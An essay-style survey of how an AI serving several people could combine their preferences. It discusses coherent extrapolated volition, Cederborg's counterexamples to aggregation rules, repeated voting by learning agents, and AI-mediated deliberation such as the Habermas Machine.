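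Existing systems offer some support for this. Reward models that give each answer a single score can't represent majority cycles, and the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had a place for only one user. Engineers made both choices for technical reasons, and each made it harder to serve several people. They could reverse these choices fairly easily, but nobody knows whether that will be true of more advanced systems.

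The other side gets support from Grietzer's further point that people manage to be kind and useful to their friends without knowing everything their friends care about. An AI might likewise be safe without a complete account of anyone's values, in which case combining such accounts correctly would matter less.

The third premise assumes that people will still be able to work out what they want once they have powerful AI. Critics of Christiano's definition doubt this. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people more power than their moral habits can cope with, invent entertainments they can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One proposed safeguard is for the AI to avoid irreversible actions until it understands people's values better, but what counts as irreversible depends on those values. The household robot can undo cutting down a tree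 by planting another if Ben valued the tree for its shade, but not if Ana valued it because her grandmother planted it.

Defenders reply that an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants won't take an action if it can predict that the operator would object. This is a good reply for one operator. But with two operators, the AI needs an aggregation rule to decide what to do when Ana would object and Ben wouldn't.

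### Whether a superintelligence would find a better rule

The argument for leaving aggregation to AI is that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be better at the mathematics of bargaining and would have strong reasons to get it right, because it would otherwise lose out in negotiations. Any bargaining solution people work out today would therefore be redundant.

One reply is that advanced AIs will probably descend from today's language models, and may bargain in whatever way their training taught them, without reconsidering it. If enough of them learned the same approach, later systems would have a reason to adopt it too. People could then influence how AIs bargain, but only during training. This reply is a guess about future systems, and it is weaker if they can revise their own habits.

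The stronger reply is that better mathematics wouldn't settle the question. Nash's product rule, for example, can yield a different policy if the baseline changes from the status quo to the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence would get the same two answers faster. To decide which baseline is right, it would need a standard for judging baselines, and someone has to supply that standard or build an AI that will find one.

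### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to supply such a standard is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

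Extrapolating further is harder, and the AI would track three problems that Yudkowsky names: "spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how far they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. The AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

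Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI is supposed to leave them alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article on the proposal, gives the example of an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips but doesn't interfere with their pizza toppings. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

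The argument for CEV is that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on a way to find it. Suppose one scientist thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another thinks it is a million times smaller. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one in between, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence. Similarly, Ana and Ben might both accept an AI that does what they would agree on after full reflection, while each expects to be proved right.

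But an electron has a mass whatever the two scientists think, and there may be no answer on which Ana and Ben would converge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* grants that many moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an AI that could predict the consequences might end their dispute. Forethought still expects only very limited moral convergence. People with different values agree today that health and wealth are worth having largely because both are useful for almost any goal, so this agreement doesn't show that they share the same goals.

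The AI would also need instructions before it could extrapolate anything. Yudkowsky hopes that the first version could work out what procedure people would prefer and replace itself with that, so the programmers don't have to get everything right. But he acknowledges that the programmers still choose where the process starts. He leaves open whether different starting points would all lead to the same result or to different results, each endorsed by its own standards.

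The programmers have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital recommends everyone now alive, with equal weight. If animals or the dead ought to count, it argues, the living would decide this on reflection and the AI would include them. But the same argument would justify extrapolating only the programmers, since they too might decide on reflection to include everyone else. Arbital therefore also relies on the practical point that living people, unlike animals and the dead, can oppose a project that leaves them out.

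A commenter on the article doubted that this makes the living an obvious choice. Others could propose weighting people by their present influence, or counting everyone who has ever lived or future generations. If the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, the commenter added, each party should get enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct the project. Like the steel and forest systems, they could refuse a deal that offered them less than they could get without it.

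Arbital also considers what to do if 90 per cent of people would, on full reflection, endorse a world in which they could own artificial minds as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests a vote based on the extrapolated wishes of everyone who contributed to the project. If the contributors reject the result, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, and the designers would have to build in the safeguard before the AI began to extrapolate.

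Even supporters of CEV don't intend it for the first advanced AI. Arbital describes it as far too difficult for that and suggests starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks. Such an AI would still have to serve the people who give it tasks, and CEV wouldn't help with their disagreements in the meantime.

### Rules that fail when they govern everyone

Thomas Cederborg analyses what would happen if an AI perfectly carried out a proposed set of goals. He has found serious faults in several rules that sound reasonable, including a version of CEV in which delegates bargain on each person's behalf. If the delegates can't agree, one randomly chosen person gets their way. This is the same random-choice baseline that harmlessly gave Ana and Ben a coin toss between the fence and the attic.

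Suppose 99 per cent of people want the same good future, which each of them values at 1, and they value having nothing at 0. The other 1 per cent want everybody else tortured, which the majority value at −100. If a random person decided, a member of the majority could expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than having nothing. The majority would gain by letting the 1 per cent take all the world's resources in return for not torturing anyone. The worse the harm a group wants to do, the more it can demand, and an ordinary ban on threats wouldn't help because the group isn't bluffing. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's article, and called it more than enough reason not to use a random person's decision as the baseline.

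Adding up utilities after variance scaling has a different fault, which is that one person with a very narrow preference can outvote everyone else. Suppose there are N possible futures, all counted equally, and Bob gives one of them a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation of his utilities is about 1/√N, so after scaling his favourite is worth about √N more than any other future. Someone who gives 1 to half the futures and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap between their best and worst futures is only 2 after scaling. Bob can therefore outvote 8 billion such people if N is above about 2.6 × 10²⁰, and an AI that could rearrange the world in detail would have far more futures than that to choose from. Range scaling avoids this by making the gap between best and worst the same for everyone.

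Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner have the opposite weakness. If 51 per cent of people agree on everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 per cent suffer, an AI following such a rule would make the minority suffer. Majorities in ordinary politics rarely go this far, partly because doing so might start a civil war, a risk that a sufficiently powerful AI would remove.

Cederborg concludes that the problem is the very idea of an AI that does what a group wants. In his example, everyone except Dave wants him to stop being the kind of person who cracks his knuckles, and the AI could change him without side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while one that gives each person real influence over its preferences about that person would leave him alone. No AI can do both, and Cederborg considers such influence necessary for even basic safety.

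The example closely resembles Sen's paradox, and one can answer it the same way. People could agree on a rule that combines their preferences about shared matters and gives each person a veto over changes to their own mind. Cederborg wouldn't count this as doing what the group wants, but it would still be an aggregation rule. His argument is a better reason to include such vetoes in the rule from the start than to give up on aggregation.

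Newer proposals have the same problem. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) suggests aligning AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". John offers this as the next-best option for people who can't impose their own values on an AGI or think that doing so would be wrong. A 51 per cent majority couldn't simply get its way, and unusual values would keep some place in the future. If a few kinds of outcome are vastly more valuable than all others, and people disagree about which, a compromise would probably also include some of them.

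One critic replied that being responsive to everyone's values sounds good almost by definition, but that any actual system would have to make trade-offs that the description hides. Cederborg's cases show how much these trade-offs matter. A process that is sensitive to everyone's entire value function has to be sensitive to Bob's, and to those of people who want others tortured. The critic would rely more on trade, perhaps after redistributing wealth, since trade already lets people get much of what they want without a central decision. John largely agreed that trade works well if people start out roughly equal. Someone would still have to decide how equal they should be, and trade doesn't protect people who have nothing to sell.

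Cederborg's final argument is against building an AI that follows instructions first and then asking it how to combine humanity's values, as many people expect to do. He objects that choosing a rule for combining values isn't a technical task with an answer to discover, and that an AI that doesn't already know what would make a rule bad can't notice that it is steering people towards a bad one. Even if the AI first shut down every rival project, the people in charge might have little time to reflect, because they could lose an election or a power struggle to people with other values.

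He is probably right that the choice can't be handed over completely, but an assistant can be useful without knowing which rule is best. It could work out what a rule would do in thousands of cases and let people judge the results, much as Cederborg's own example persuaded Yudkowsky. Still, the history of that example supports starting early, because the bargaining version of CEV was fairly popular for years before anyone pointed out the fault, even though finding it took only simple arithmetic.

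### Starting with a hospital

In 2020 Samuel Dylan Martin argued that aggregation can't wait for a world-governing AI, because much more modest systems will need it. An AI that runs a hospital has to balance the wishes of patients, doctors and managers. If its developers had taught it to serve only one person, moving it to a group would put it in a situation unlike its training, where AI systems often make mistakes.

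Examples from medicine give his view some support. *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage* (Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, 2020) proposed a system that would learn the preferences of committee members deciding who got treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic, then recommend a compromise policy. The heart transplant policy that Zilberstein and colleagues computed in 2026 is a more recent example.

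Martin was answering a common view that researchers should learn to elicit one person's preferences before they think about combining the preferences of several people. Elicitation is hard because people's actions reflect both what they want and their biases, and we can't separate the two by looking at actions alone. Martin suggested also asking people what they approve of. Someone might spend money as though next year hardly mattered but approve of saving. That gap could reveal a bias, or it could mean that she approves of saving only because it sounds respectable, so the AI would still need some assumption about whether to trust her actions or her stated approval.

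The two tasks are also harder to do in sequence than this view suggests. Ge and colleagues showed that a rule that protects minorities needs two comparisons from each person, while a rule that maximises average utility may need only one. Developers who choose a rule only after collecting data may not have the data it needs.

To aggregate preferences, Martin proposed repeated voting among learning agents. Each person gets an agent that has learned their preferences. The agents vote, see the result, and may change their votes in the next round, until the winner stops changing. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) describes one such system, in which each agent's reward depends on how high its person ranks the current winner. People would find dozens of rounds tedious, but *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) points out that this would not be a problem for software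 voting on their behalf.

Suppose nine department heads have to decide how to use a spare ward. Four rank intensive care first, surgery second and rehabilitation third. Three rank surgery first, then rehabilitation, then intensive care. The last two rank rehabilitation first, then surgery, then intensive care. If they all vote for their favourites, intensive care wins with four votes. But once the two who voted for rehabilitation learn that it can't win, they switch to surgery, which then wins by five to four. No one can then get a result they prefer by changing their own vote. Surgery is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote. So strategic voting, the problem raised by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, leads to a better result here than honest voting.

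The method works less well when there is no Condorcet winner. In the family choosing between coast, mountains and city, each destination gets one vote in the first round, so the tie-breaking rule decides. If ties go to the city, the mother, who likes it least, switches to the mountains, which then win. If ties go to the coast, the father, who likes it least, switches to the city, which then wins. In either case, nobody can get a result they prefer by switching again, so the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule that probably nobody considered.

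The results may still be good on average. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (2021) argues that repeated voting improves social welfare, and *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses learning agents to look for compromises over public spending. But repeated voting is still an aggregation rule, with assumptions about who gets an agent and how much each vote counts. Martin accepted this and presented the method as a workable approximation for groups of any size. A 2017 proposal to let models of people's moral views vote, quoted in Conitzer's lecture slides (2023), left open the question "Whose preferences should count".

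Critch argues more urgently for starting now. In *Some AI research areas*, he scores research fields by how much they could help prevent human extinction. Computational social choice, the study of voting and similar rules with the tools of computer science, gets 7 out of 10, while preference learning gets 1. He argues that as AI systems become faster and more capable, people won't be able to supervise everything they do, so parts of government will have to be automated and will need ways to take many people's interests into account. He also thinks the largest share of the danger comes from problems other than single systems disobeying their users or creators, so solving intent alignment would leave most of the danger in place.

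The scores are one researcher's judgements, and readers questioned them. A social choice rule needs preferences as its input, so it is odd to rate social choice so far above preference learning, unless companies will solve preference learning anyway to improve their products. It is also unclear how much governing AI requires new aggregation rules rather than the same improvements that any government needs.

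### AI that helps people agree

An AI can also help people reach agreement themselves. In the best-known experiments, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, a system called the Habermas Machine worked with small groups of people in Britain on divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. The members criticised this statement, and the system revised it.

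More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. In one comparison, group members preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The lead is fairly small, and the mediators were participants whom the researchers had picked at random to write for their group, not professionals. Members' views also moved closer together during the process. The experiments used a voting rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a different rule could have selected a different statement for the same group.

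Larger exercises use AI mainly to translate, sort and summarise what people say. *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (Landemore, 2023) reports that Meta brought together 6,000 users from 32 countries in December 2022, who took part in 19 languages. In early 2025, the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked its residents what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. AI tools from Google organised the results, which were more than a town meeting could handle. But the participants chose to take part, so their views may differ from those of the roughly nine in ten residents who didn't.

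Some researchers want to use such methods to govern AI itself. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, point out that governments and companies, the most powerful systems today, already use them to find out what people want. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, consider them especially valuable for decisions that affect all of society. They cite Meta's forums as a first step, along with an Anthropic project in which members of the public helped write principles for a chatbot.

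People may not welcome AI's help. In 2025 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants could agree more easily but represent the public less well.

Other critics object to calling such methods democratic. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, complain that AI researchers use the word for work on voting rules that has little to do with democracy's political and historical meaning. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, warns against a "technocratic shortcut" that treats political questions as technical ones. Tech Policy Press's *To Make Sure AI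 Advances Democracy, First Ask, Who Does It Serve?* argues that a democratic decision is legitimate because of how people reach it, so AI should support their discussions and never replace them.

By that standard, the Habermas Machine is easier to defend than Martin's voting agents, because its users read the statement, criticise it and can reject it. Department heads whose agents had decided overnight how to use the ward would see only the result. They might accept this for a ward, and for the many smaller decisions nobody has time to discuss, if they could overrule the agents.

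The experiments also tested an easier task than most of those an aggregation rule has to perform. The groups had to find words that their members could endorse, and failing to do so did not deprive anyone of a kidney, a budget or a valley. A well-drafted statement can show Ana and Ben that they disagree less than they thought, or that they disagree only about whether the fence will survive the winter. If they still want different jobs done this afternoon, the robot needs a rule, although a similar discussion might help them choose one. The steel and forest systems might not even get that far, because each would have a reason to misstate its position to any mediator.
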